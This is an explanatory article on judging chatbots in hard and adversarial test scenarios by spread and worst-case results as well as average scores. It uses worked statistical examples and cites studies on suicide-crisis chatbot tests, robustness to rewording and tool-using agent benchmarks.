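# Judging chatbots on hard scenarios by spread and sharp failures as well as average scores

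## What can an average score hide?

In a scenario test, evaluators put a chatbot through a set of conversations and score how it handles each one. They use these tests where no answer key exists, such as when a user wants emotional support or describes symptoms. The main result is usually the mean score over all the conversations. A mean makes chatbots easy to compare, but it can be fairly high even if a chatbot handles most conversations well and goes badly wrong in a few. Some evaluators therefore also report how far the scores spread and how bad the worst ones are.

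### From conversation to number

A scenario is a test situation with a user, a problem and a context in which the chatbot must respond, usually over several turns. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used six invented people in suicidal crisis, each at two stages, passive thoughts of suicide and explicit planning. A language model plays the person and talks with the chatbot for 20 turns. A second language model, the judge, then checks the transcript against a scoring guide and flags harmful behaviour by the chatbot, such as describing suicide methods or playing down the risk. Each complete attempt at a scenario is called a run. Runs of the same scenario can end differently, and Liao and colleagues kept ten for each person and stage on each of eight chatbot configurations, 960 in all.

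*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives the practical reasons for having a model play the user. Human role-players are slow, expensive and inconsistent with one another. Replaying an old conversation is cheap, but it stops making sense once the chatbot asks a new question and the recorded user replies "yes" to something else. A simulated user can react to what the chatbot says, but it needs careful instructions. For example, in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), each simulated user has a psychological vulnerability and an intent, and must steer the conversation towards that intent without stating it.

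Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, fixed the user's side instead. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's turns for 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, most of the longer ones with three user turns. Each conversation comes with its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria, and each criterion carries a weight for its importance in that conversation. Three model judges vote on whether the chatbot's final reply meets each one. The score of a run is then

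score = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all the criteria

so a reply that meets criteria weighing 20 and 10, and misses one weighing 10, earns 30 out of 40, or 75%. Rein and colleagues average three runs per conversation and then average over the 718 conversations. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through dialogue, uses a coarser rule: each scenario gets a pass or a fail, and the mean is simply the pass rate. From a pass rate and the size of the set, a reader can work out how many scenarios the agent failed, but not which ones. An average of weighted scores does not allow even the count, since many small misses and a few complete failures can produce the same figure.

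### Hard scenarios, adversarial scenarios and cliffs

A hard scenario is one in which a good response is difficult to give and chatbots tend to score low. An adversarial scenario is designed to make the chatbot fail, for example through a user who resists, misleads or contradicts. The two overlap, but a scenario with a frightened user who rambles can be hard even if nobody designed it to make the chatbot fail.

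Evaluators often collect such scenarios into a stress-test set, which is deliberately harder than ordinary use. OpenAI does this for mental-health conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes the examples as "adversarially selected for high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses", and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* adds that the company built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. OpenAI also chose the medical conversations in its HealthBench set for difficulty, according to the company, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

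A cliff-like failure is a drop on a particular scenario, or past a particular level of difficulty, that is much larger than the chatbot's other results would predict. A low score alone does not qualify. A chatbot that scores 40 on easy scenarios and 35 on hard ones is poor throughout, so its score on the hard ones is predictable. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for its own model's sharp drops on specific cases and reports standard deviations beside the means.

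*TherapyProbe* (2026) reports an abrupt drop in performance for three mental-health chatbots. They had passed benchmarks in which the user states the crisis directly, but all three mishandled the crisis when a simulated user let suicidal thoughts emerge indirectly over several turns. Because the method searches for conversations that fail, the result shows that such failures exist but not how often ordinary users would encounter them.

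### Three chatbots with the same mean

Suppose that three chatbots face the same ten scenarios, each scored from 0 to 100, and that repeating a scenario would give a chatbot the same score.

| Chatbot | Scores on the ten scenarios | Mean | SD over scenarios | Mean of the two worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68, 70, 72, 69, 71, 70, 73, 67, 70, 70 | 70 | 1.8 | 67.5 |
| B | 85, 84, 86, 83, 85, 84, 86, 85, 12, 10 | 70 | 31.1 | 11 |
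| C | 99.5 on five, 40.5 on five | 70 | 31.1 | 40.5 |

The ten scores in each row add up to 700, so each chatbot has a mean of 70 and the three would tie on a leaderboard.

The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of the scores from their mean. For A, the squared differences between the scores and the mean of 70 add up to 28. Dividing by 9, one less than the number of scenarios, gives 3.1, and the square root of that is an SD of about 1.8. For B, the squared differences add up to 8,712, and the two failed scenarios account for 80% of that sum. B's SD is 31.1.

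The SD distinguishes A from B but not B from C, since B and C both have an SD of 31.1. Yet B and C behave quite differently. B does well on eight scenarios and very badly on two, while C is nearly perfect on half the scenarios and mediocre on the other half, with no score near as low as B's worst. The mean of the two worst scores shows the difference (11 for B and 40.5 for C), as would looking at the ten individual scores.

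Whether B or C is worse depends on which scores count as failures. If any score below 50 is a failure, C fails five scenarios and B fails two. If the cutoff is 30, C fails none and B still fails two. To choose between them, an evaluator has to know what a score of 40 means for the person in the conversation, and neither the mean nor the SD shows this.

Real models show the same pattern, at least outside conversation. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty language models the same questions in several equivalent wordings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had average success rates within 0.1 points of each other, but LLaMA-3 8B's knowledge was narrower and steadier. It was 10.0 points more likely to get all of five wordings right, and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right.

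Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, those two ways of counting ranked the pair in opposite orders about half the time. When two averages are equal, a model that leads on one count tends to trail on the other, largely for arithmetic reasons. Large reversals were less common, with both gaps exceeding 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. The tests covered question answering and tool use, and measured spread across wordings of a question, so they provide little direct evidence about long conversations.

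### Before chatbots

The worry that an average score can hide serious failures comes from older machine-learning work, much of it medical. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on patients who had already been treated with a chest drain, but 0.77 on the untreated patients, who were in most danger. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. The copies' scores barely varied on the standard test (standard deviation 0.1 percentage points) but varied much more on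 a stress test with pixelated images (2.4 points). Medical AI research still uses both ideas, hidden stratification in *Beyond Metadata* (2026) and the stress tests in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025).

### One user, one conversation

A person in crisis has one conversation with the chatbot. If it is the kind on which B scores 10, B's eight good scores in other people's conversations don't help that person. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* makes the same point about health care, where one wrong answer can outweigh dozens of correct ones.

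An average score can hide how unevenly failures are spread across runs. In Liao and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 red flags per run, but the judge flagged only 48.3% of its runs, so those runs averaged more than four flags each. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 flags, with at least one in 46.7% of runs, or about three per flagged run. Liao and colleagues put both chatbots in their safest tier and read most of these flags as isolated misjudgements, yet between 10% and 23% of the two chatbots' runs contained five or more. All of these figures call for caution because a single model, GPT-5.4, did the flagging, although six experts reviewed the definitions in the scoring guide.

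DistressBench shows an even wider gap between average scores and performance in individual conversations. Its best model earned 88.4% of the available weight but met every criterion in only 40.4% of conversations. For the median model, the figures were 71.4% and 2.3%.

Most of those are probably not cliffs. A conversation has 9.6 criteria on average. A chatbot that met each criterion independently with a probability of 0.884 would meet all of them about 31% of the time, and at 0.714 about 4% of the time. This estimate is rough because it ignores the weights and the differences between conversations, but the observed rates are fairly close to it. Small misses scattered over many conversations would produce those rates without any collapse.

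Another finding by Rein and colleagues is more worrying. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, pooled over 25 models, it then missed at least one step that the clinicians had asked for to connect the user with help. Most of these conversations still offered some route to a human being, but 5.5% of them never did. The mean of 71.4% does not show this last group, whose users are presumably the people the test exists to protect.

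An average can hide a failure when the test set contains very few of the relevant scenarios. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) counted 36 queries about self-harm and 73 about suicidal thoughts across the health benchmarks it examined, together less than 0.7% of all queries. If every query were weighted equally, a chatbot that scored zero on all of these would lose less than one point out of 100. Only 14 of these queries came from the conversational benchmarks, which most closely resemble chatbot use.

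### What the mean is good for

The mean is still a good measure of a chatbot's total benefit. If scenarios appear in the test in the same proportions as in real use, and a one-point gain is worth the same anywhere on the scale, then the expected total benefit over N conversations is N times the mean, regardless of the SD or the worst scores.

If scenarios like the two that the invented chatbot B failed made up one in a thousand real conversations, and the other eight kinds were equally common among the rest, B would average about 84.7 in real use, while A would stay at about 70. Over a million conversations, B would do far more good than A, but it would also give about a thousand people a conversation that scores roughly 11.

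Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how bad those thousand conversations are. The failures would cancel out B's advantage only if each were about 14,700 points worse than what A would have offered the same person. Clumsy advice about a job interview could not be that bad, but a conversation that contributes to a death might be, and a scale that stops at 0 cannot record harm of that size. The mean is calculated correctly, but it relies on the false assumption that every point is worth the same.

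The other assumption, that the test resembles real use, is false for a stress-test set, which is deliberately made up of hard cases. OpenAI warns in both of its documents that error rates on its hard cases do not represent average traffic. The average score on such a set can still show whether a new version handles the same hard cases better than the old one. To estimate total benefit from that score, an evaluator would also need to know how often each kind of case comes up among real users.

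## What does standard deviation measure, and does it add anything to the mean?

Evaluators who report a mean of 70 with an SD of 31 also need to say which scores they used to compute the SD. Scores can differ because some scenarios are harder, because the chatbot did better or worse on a second attempt at the same scenario, because the user worded the same request differently, or because two judges disagreed about one transcript. Each of these sources has its own SD. Some of these SDs add information to the mean, but the easiest one to compute, the SD of a single set of pass/fail scores, does not.

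### Four sources of spread

Between-scenario spread is variation in a chatbot's expected score from one scenario to another. If a chatbot reliably does well in a conversation about a lost job and badly in one about self-harm, repeating the test won't remove the difference. Between-run spread is variation in score when evaluators repeat the same scenario. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs with the same opening can diverge, and a simulated user that improvises its replies can make them diverge further.

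An evaluator can also rewrite the user's messages, with typos or in a different tone, without changing the problem. The SD over these rewrites shows how much the score depends on phrasing. Finally, the evaluator can give one transcript to several judges, or to the same judge several times. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) did something similar for machine-written summaries and traced about 53% of the variance in scores to the summaries and 47% to the evaluator. An SD that seems to show a chatbot's inconsistency may therefore partly come from the judge.

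If a test runs each scenario once, with one wording and one judgement, its standard deviation combines differences between scenarios with variation due to the run, the wording and the judgement, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

### Splitting the variance

SDs from different sources do not add up, but variances, which are their squares, do. For a set of scenarios with repeated runs, the law of total variance is

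total variance = variance of the scenario means + average variance within scenarios

or, with Y for the score of a run and s for the scenario,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | s]) + E[Var(Y | s)]

For the first term, the evaluator averages the runs of each scenario and takes the variance of those averages. This is the between-scenario part. For the second, the evaluator takes the variance of the runs within each scenario and averages it over the scenarios, which gives the between-run part. (These variances divide by the number of scores and not by one less, so that the two parts add up exactly.)

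Suppose two chatbots, D and E, face 400 scenarios that a judge marks as pass (1) or fail (0). D always passes the same 300 and always fails the other 100. E passes each scenario with a probability of 0.75, so in one run per scenario it also passes about 300. Both have an expected mean of 0.75, and the SD of their scores is about 0.433.

Repeated runs show the difference. On a second attempt, D fails the same 100 scenarios. E passes about 75 of the 100 it had failed and fails about 75 of the 300 it had passed.

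| | Chatbot D | Chatbot E |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score per scenario | 1 on 300 scenarios, 0 on 100 | 0.75 on all 400 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Variance of the scenario means | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Average variance within scenarios | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Total variance | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| SD of single scores | 0.433 | 0.433 |

The 0.1875 in both columns comes from the same sum. Three quarters of the scores lie 0.25 above the mean and one quarter lie 0.75 below it, so the sum is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875. It runs over scenarios for D and over the possible results of each scenario for E.

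A developer who wants to repair D can read the 100 scenarios it fails and may find that they have something in common, such as a user who hints at a crisis without naming it, but there is no such list for E. Trying again helps a user of E, since two attempts in a row fail only 6.25% of the time, but it never helps a user whose problem is one that D fails. A randomly chosen person who has one conversation faces a 25% risk with either chatbot, but with D the whole risk falls on people with certain kinds of problem, who may also be the most vulnerable.

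The split needs care when runs are few, because luck alone makes observed pass rates differ between scenarios. With five runs of each scenario, E's observed pass rates would have a variance of 0.1875 ÷ 5 = 0.0375 across scenarios, and an SD of 0.19. An evaluator who treated those differences as real would conclude that E had weak scenarios. To correct for this, the evaluator estimates the within-scenario variance, divides it by the number of runs and subtracts the result from the variance of the scenario means.

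Wording fits into the same scheme. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study of how rewording affects language models on standard benchmarks, derive a version with three levels. Applied to scenarios, it is

total variance = variance of the scenario means + average variance of the wording means within a scenario + average variance of the runs within a wording

Suppose that E's pass rate of 0.75 is 0.9 when the user is direct and 0.6 when the user is vague, in every scenario and with both wordings equally common. Each wording's mean is 0.15 from 0.75, so wording contributes 0.15², or 0.0225, to the variance. Variation between runs with the same wording contributes the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.4, which is 0.165, so the total is still 0.1875. Wording accounts for only 12% of the variance, yet E fails four times as often with vague users as with direct ones (40%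 against 10%). A factor can therefore account for a small share of the variance and still make a large difference to the users who get worse results.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly splits benchmark noise into differences between questions and differences between repeated answers to the same question. When it compares two models on the same questions, repeated answers typically contribute the larger part. But comparing models this way removes much of the between-question spread, because the difficulty of a question that is hard for both models cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The result therefore does not mean that most models resemble E.

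### Where the SD restates the mean

For pass/fail scores, the SD follows from the pass rate. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so with a pass rate of p the mean of the squared scores is also p. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, or p − p², which gives

SD = √(p(1 − p))

When single pass/fail scores are pooled, the pass rate determines the SD. A pass rate of 0.75 or 0.25 always gives an SD of 0.433, a pass rate of 0.9 gives 0.3, and a pass rate of 0.99 gives about 0.1, so reporting this SD next to the pass rate adds no information. The SD of the scenario means, which requires repeated runs, can't be calculated from the pass rate. It is 0.433 for D and 0 for E.

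Graded scores leave more freedom, but not unlimited freedom. If every score lies between 0 and 1, no score is smaller than its own square, so the mean of the squares cannot exceed the mean m. It follows that

SD ≤ √(m(1 − m))

On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible SD is about 46 points at a mean of 70 and about 22 points at a mean of 95. The SD must therefore shrink as a chatbot's mean approaches either end of the scale. Suppose a developer raises a chatbot's mean from 70 to 95 and reports that the SD fell from 31 to 20. The old SD was 68% of the largest possible value, and the new one is 92% of it. Relative to the room available, the scores have become less even, and they probably include a few very bad conversations that the new average doesn't show.

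An unusually good result also raises the SD as much as a bad one equally far from the mean. If one chatbot scores 59 on nine scenarios and 14 on the tenth, and another scores 50 on nine and 95 on the tenth, both have a mean of 54.5 and an SD of 14.2, even though only the first has a serious failure.

A uniformly poor chatbot has a low SD. For example, one that scores 10 on every scenario has an SD of 0. If its developers fixed its responses to eight out of ten scenarios, the SD would rise sharply, although no user would be worse off.

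The same effect appears on real leaderboards, where a model that nearly always fails can look dependable because its scores have little room to vary. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. ToRR rates robustness by how little a model's score on an example varies when the prompt format changes. Of the 14 models listed for its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B has the highest robustness (0.63) but an accuracy of 4%. The most accurate model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reaches 47% and has a robustness of 0.59. Models with accuracies of 28% and 34% have the lowest robustness, 0.47.

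One remedy is to leave out the cases that a model never gets right. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training models to cope with rewording, measures variance across wordings only on examples that the model solves under at least one wording. This way, a model gets no credit for failing consistently. In a stress test for chatbots, however, the scenarios that a chatbot fails under every wording are the most alarming, so an evaluator who leaves them out of the standard deviation has to count them separately.

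### Does consistency follow from performance?

The formulas set limits on the SD but don't show where real models fall within them. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that consistency largely comes with competence, because a model that has mastered a task answers the same way however the question is phrased. They conclude that measuring robustness separately may deserve less emphasis.

They tested nine open-weight (downloadable) models on six datasets, ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive to answering graduate-level science questions, with 100 examples from each. They ran each example in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples in the prompt, three noise conditions (no noise, spaces replaced by another character, or a random string at the beginning and end) and two randomness settings. A model counted as robust on an example only if all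 24 answers agreed. Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, and robustness rose by slightly more than one point for each point of accuracy.

High accuracy makes agreement likely even by chance, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the models with a random baseline that works like chatbot E, with the same chance of success on every attempt. With 97% accuracy, such a baseline would get all 24 configurations right on only 48% of the examples (0.97²⁴). On the film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, the baseline gave 33% to 54% agreement, depending on the model, while the real models reached 81% to 94%.

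Real models are therefore much closer to D than to E on these tests, in that they tend to fail the same questions each time. This consistency under rewording is encouraging, but it does not rule out severe failures on particular scenarios. The measure captures only whether a model's answers agree, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 24 times would count as robust on that question. D could be perfectly robust by this definition and still fail a quarter of its scenarios every time.

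The figure of 92.4% also depends on the range of tasks. Average accuracy ran from 97% on the film reviews to 45% on the science questions, so much of the correlation probably arises because models' answers vary more on hard datasets than on easy ones. Someone choosing between two chatbots faces the narrower question of whether two models with the same mean on the same test are equally consistent. In the study, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but the larger model gave the same answer in all 24 configurations on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

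Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider such differences between models modest compared with the overall trend. They limit their conclusion to light changes to a question that preserve its meaning. They did not test closed commercial models, strong adversarial attacks or tool use.

### Averages that cancel out

In the same study, no single type of change had much effect. Choices such as the paraphrase or the randomness setting each explained at most 0.5% of the variance in correctness. Wording could still matter for individual questions, because this kind of test compares averages over all the questions, and gains on some can cancel losses on others.

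Suppose every scenario in a test has a blunt wording and an indirect one, and a chatbot passes half of the scenarios only in the blunt wording and the other half only in the indirect wording. Each wording has a pass rate of 50%, so the SD of the two averages is zero, even though the result of every scenario depends on how the user words it.

Sadrieh measures how common this is. For each dataset, the global span is the gap between the average scores of the best and the worst wording. The local span is the gap between the best and the worst score on a single example, averaged over the examples. The global span can never be larger, because a wording that is best on average need not be best for each example. From these two, Sadrieh calculates

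interaction fraction = 1 − global span ÷ local span

In the blunt and indirect example, the global span is 0 and the local span is 1, so the fraction is 1. The fraction would be 0 if one wording were best for every example and another were worst for every example.

Sadrieh trained four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using several methods and tested them on 11 datasets with 5 to 15 human-written wordings each. The interaction fraction averaged 54%, so comparing the best and worst wordings would have missed more than half of the variation on single examples. It exceeded 70% on a test of logical inference and a test of word meanings, but was only about 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few wordings did badly throughout.

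A high fraction does not prove that particular wordings suit particular examples. A model whose answers flipped arbitrarily with every change of wording would also score close to 1, because its errors would even out in the averages. The fraction was lower in the larger model of each family, falling from 66% to 41% between the two Qwen models, so it could be much smaller for today's leading chatbots. At any model size, though, averaging over scenarios before comparing wordings can hide the effect.

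Repeated runs can mislead in the same way. Some evaluators run a whole test several times and report the SD of the overall means. For E, with 400 scenarios, that SD would be 0.433 ÷ √400, or about 0.02. This makes E look very steady, even though any two runs would give different results on about 150 of the 400 scenarios.

### Equal scores, unequal losses

Romanou and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is not enough. They took six multiple-choice benchmarks and changed the questions in 15 ways that were meant to keep the correct answer the same, including typos, extra spaces, rows of quotation marks around the prompt and paraphrases. They tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight ones, then split each model's variance into between-question and within-question variance. The within-question share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more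 than a quarter for the commercial ones.

Those shares are upper limits because each model answered each version of a question once, so any flip that would have happened anyway on a second attempt counts as an effect of wording. The effects also varied widely between models, with paraphrases lowering scores by about one point or less for Claude Opus 4.5 and most of the open-weight models, but by more than five for GPT-5. Typos lowered scores far more, but the standard setting gave each word a 50% chance of receiving one, which is worse than most people's typing. A share of variance also doesn't measure the amount of harm, because the total variance of pass/fail scores is p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, so half of it is a much smaller quantity for a model with 95% accuracy than for one with 60%.

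Romanou and colleagues also found that a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Many of these were probably small swaps. With typos, for instance, the rank correlation between the old and new orders was still 0.82, where 1 means an identical order.

The most useful evidence for this question comes from the results of individual models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B started with almost the same average accuracy, 78.6% and 78.5%. When rows of quotation marks surrounded the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 2 points and Qwen3-8B lost more than 16. This difference could not be predicted from the original averages.

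In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps among tool-using agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. Ten models attempted 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law from the APEX-Agents benchmark, and 25 software tasks from another benchmark, Toolathlon. Each task also came in 12 damaged versions, made by removing information, adding irrelevant information or introducing errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. A separate model checked that each damaged task could still be solved, although in some cases the agent first had to ask the user for the missing information.

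Perturbation lowered every model's score on both benchmarks, by an average of 22% of the original score on the professional tasks and 26% on the software tasks. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the unperturbed professional tasks, but under perturbation Hunyuan-3-High's score fell by 15.5% and Qwen3.8-Max's by 43.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score of the ten models and the largest drop.

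| Test | Model | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, quotation marks added | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 62.0 |
| APEX-Agents, 12 kinds of damage | Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 |
| APEX-Agents, 12 kinds of damage | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 |

The size of the agents' losses is uncertain because each model attempted each of the 25 original tasks only once. Given the limit on the SD, the standard error of a mean of 64 could be as large as 9.6 points, so the tie between Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max may be partly luck. If Qwen3.8-Max did unusually well on its original attempts, part of its later drop is a return to its normal level. The scores under perturbation are steadier because they average 300 attempts per model, although those attempts all derive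 from the same 25 tasks.

Xu and colleagues also compared the losses with a general index of each model's ability. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and, with only ten models, not statistically significant. A model's robustness ranking on one benchmark barely predicted its ranking on the other. On the software tasks, missing information in the user's request did by far the most harm, while on the professional tasks several kinds of change, mostly damaged procedures or irrelevant additions, were about equally harmful.

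These results contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' findings less directly than they seem to. An agent given a false description of its tools faces a harder task rather than a reworded one, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues excluded that situation from their claim. The multiple-choice results challenge their claim more directly, because quotation marks around a question don't change its meaning.

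The matched pairs also don't show that the SD would have revealed the weakness. Pass/fail scores with means of 78.6% and 78.5% both have an SD of 0.41. The difference showed up in a second mean, taken under worse conditions. An evaluator who suspects a hidden weakness learns more from changing the scenarios and measuring again than from computing the SD of existing scores.

An average can also hide problems in successful runs. When Xu and colleagues counted the tokens (pieces of text) that Hunyuan-3-High processed in its successful runs, the mean rose by 73% under perturbation while the median barely changed. A few very long runs accounted for the increase in the mean, and the median hid them. Neither figure showed that there were only a few such runs.

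### Evidence from conversations

*Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that is closer to a conversation with a distressed user than multiple-choice questions or software tasks are. A model explains a radiology report to a simulated patient over several turns and answers questions about the images. The patient has a hidden profile that sets education, health literacy and mood. Yao and colleagues tested 13 models on 150 cases, and a language model scored the dialogues from 1 to 5.

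They also found that the overall ranking of the models did not depend on a few favourable groups of diseases. The rankings within the 20 disease groups agreed closely with the overall ranking, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.925 and a minimum of 0.871. The average score varied by only 0.27 points across disease groups, compared with 1.23 points across models. The ranking was slightly less stable across patient profiles, with a mean correlation of 0.884 and a minimum of 0.791.

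This supports the sceptics of spread when the aim is to rank models of very different ability. The overall mean is enough for that, and a breakdown by group rarely changes the order. But the 13 models ranged from one with 2 billion parameters to GPT-5.1, and models that far apart will keep their order under most conditions. The result is weaker evidence about two strong chatbots with nearly equal means. Each group score is also an average over several cases (the five hardest of the larger disease groups had six to eight cases each), so one disastrous conversation could go unnoticed.

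A rank correlation is also unaffected by any drop that all the models share. In the same results, the average score was 3.24 with anxious patients and 3.23 with confused patients, but only 2.56 with angry patients. If every model's score falls by the same amount with angry patients, the ranking doesn't change and the correlation is 1, even though angry patients get worse explanations.

Between anxious and angry patients, the GPT models' scores dropped by 0.27 points on average, while those of the Qwen3-VL models, excluding the smallest, dropped by 0.95. A clinic that expects angry patients would need to see the scores for angry patients separately, because neither the overall mean nor the stable ranking shows them.

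## Which measures look at the worst results directly?

Evaluators who worry about bad conversations also use measures that, unlike the SD, cover only the worst results. Some cover the scenarios that a chatbot handles worst, and others cover its worst attempt when evaluators repeat a single scenario. A chatbot can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

### The low end of a set of scores

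The simplest measure is the minimum, the lowest score in the set. A low percentile is less extreme. The 10th percentile, for example, is the score that about a tenth of the scores fall at or below. The worst-fifth average is the mean of the lowest 20% of scores, so with n scores

worst-fifth average = sum of the lowest 0.2n scores ÷ 0.2n

People in finance use the same calculation to average the losses on the worst days, and call it conditional value at risk (CVaR). Evaluators can also pick a threshold and report the share of scores that reach it.

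Suppose a chatbot faces 100 scenarios and scores 80 on each one that it handles and 0 on each one that it fails. The measures react quite differently as the failures increase. (The 10th percentile here is the tenth-lowest score.)

| Scenarios failed | Mean | Minimum | 10th percentile | Worst-fifth average | Share scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2 | 0 | 80 | 76 | 99% |
| 9 | 72.8 | 0 | 80 | 44 | 91% |
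| 30 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The minimum score drops to 0 at the first failure, so it is the same after one failure as after fifty. Minimums from tests of different lengths also aren't comparable, because a longer test gives the same chatbot more chances to fail. A chatbot that fails a random 2% of its runs has an 18% chance of at least one failure in 10 runs and a 64% chance in 50.

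The 10th percentile, by contrast, stays at 80 through nine complete failures and drops to 0 at the tenth. The average of the worst fifth falls with each failure until the twentieth, when it reaches 0 and cannot fall further. It also dilutes rare failures, since a single failure averaged with nineteen scores of 80 still gives 76. An evaluator looking for a problem that occurs in one conversation in a thousand needs a much smaller fraction than a fifth, and far more scenarios.

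The share above a threshold counts the failures correctly in all four rows, but it doesn't distinguish a score of 49 from a score of 0.

On pass/fail scores, the worst-fifth average has the same problem as the SD, because the pass rate determines it. With a pass rate of p, it equals 5p − 4, or 0 if p is below 0.8. With graded scores, the mean limits the worst-fifth average but doesn't determine it. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the mean is m, the worst-fifth average is at least 5m − 4, because the other four fifths cannot score above 1. A mean of 95 out of 100 therefore guarantees a worst-fifth average of at least 75, but the worst 1% of scores could all be 0.

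### How much one bad run can matter

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) used most of these measures on eight tool-using agents in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Each agent had to collect trade records from a simulated online service that returned errors, duplicates and irrelevant rows, and then submit a clean list. Each agent attempted five tasks ten times each, with newly generated data every time, for a total of 50 runs per agent. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of true records the agent found. An agent that submits only correct records but misses a third of the true ones scores 0.80.

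The table shows three of the models. The last column and GPT-4o's worst-fifth average follow from the paper's results for each task.

| Model | Mean | Minimum | Worst-fifth average | Share at 0.9 or above | Share at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0 | 0.720 | 72% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0 | 0.320 | 48% | 88% |

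GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same mean, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the two would look equivalent in a report of means alone. Haiku is well ahead on the worst-fifth average, but only because of a single failed GPT-5 run. GPT-5's ten lowest scores are one 0 and nine scores of 0.80. If the failed run had also scored 0.80, GPT-5's worst-fifth average would have been 0.80 and the two models would have tied.

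The comparison is also not quite fair, because GPT-5's scores could vary more. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 wherever they could, but GPT-5 does not accept that setting and ran with its provider's default. Haiku scored exactly 0.824 in all ten runs of the task on which GPT-5 had its complete failure.

The threshold determines which of the two models looks more reliable. GPT-5 leads at 0.9 because it produces a perfect list more often, and Haiku leads at 0.5 because it never fails badly. GPT-5 is probably the better choice if someone checks every list before using it. But if the lists go straight into another system, one empty list may do more harm than many slightly incomplete ones.

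GPT-4o's zeros all came from the task with duplicate records, so Zhang and colleagues ran that task 30 more times and read the transcripts. Every run began with a request for page 0, which the service rejected because it numbers its pages from 1. In 14 runs the agent tried page 1 after three or four rejections and then solved the task perfectly. In the other 16 it repeated the same request four to nine times, gave up and submitted an empty list with a note that it could not fetch the data. The error message included a flag suggesting a retry, so the test was partly at fault. Reading a few transcripts was enough to find this pattern, which can't be seen in the task's average score of 0.4.

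Zhang and colleagues also define a "reliability gap", the ordinary mean minus the worst score at the hardest level. In their comparison of the eight models, the gap is the mean of all 50 runs minus the lowest of them. GPT-5 has the largest gap, 0.930. When the minimum is 0, the gap equals the mean. GPT-5 had one complete failure and GPT-4o had six, yet GPT-5's gap is larger than GPT-4o's (0.805) only because GPT-5 did better on average. Two weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0 in every run, so their gap is 0, the best value possible. Anyone who reports the gap should also report the minimum.

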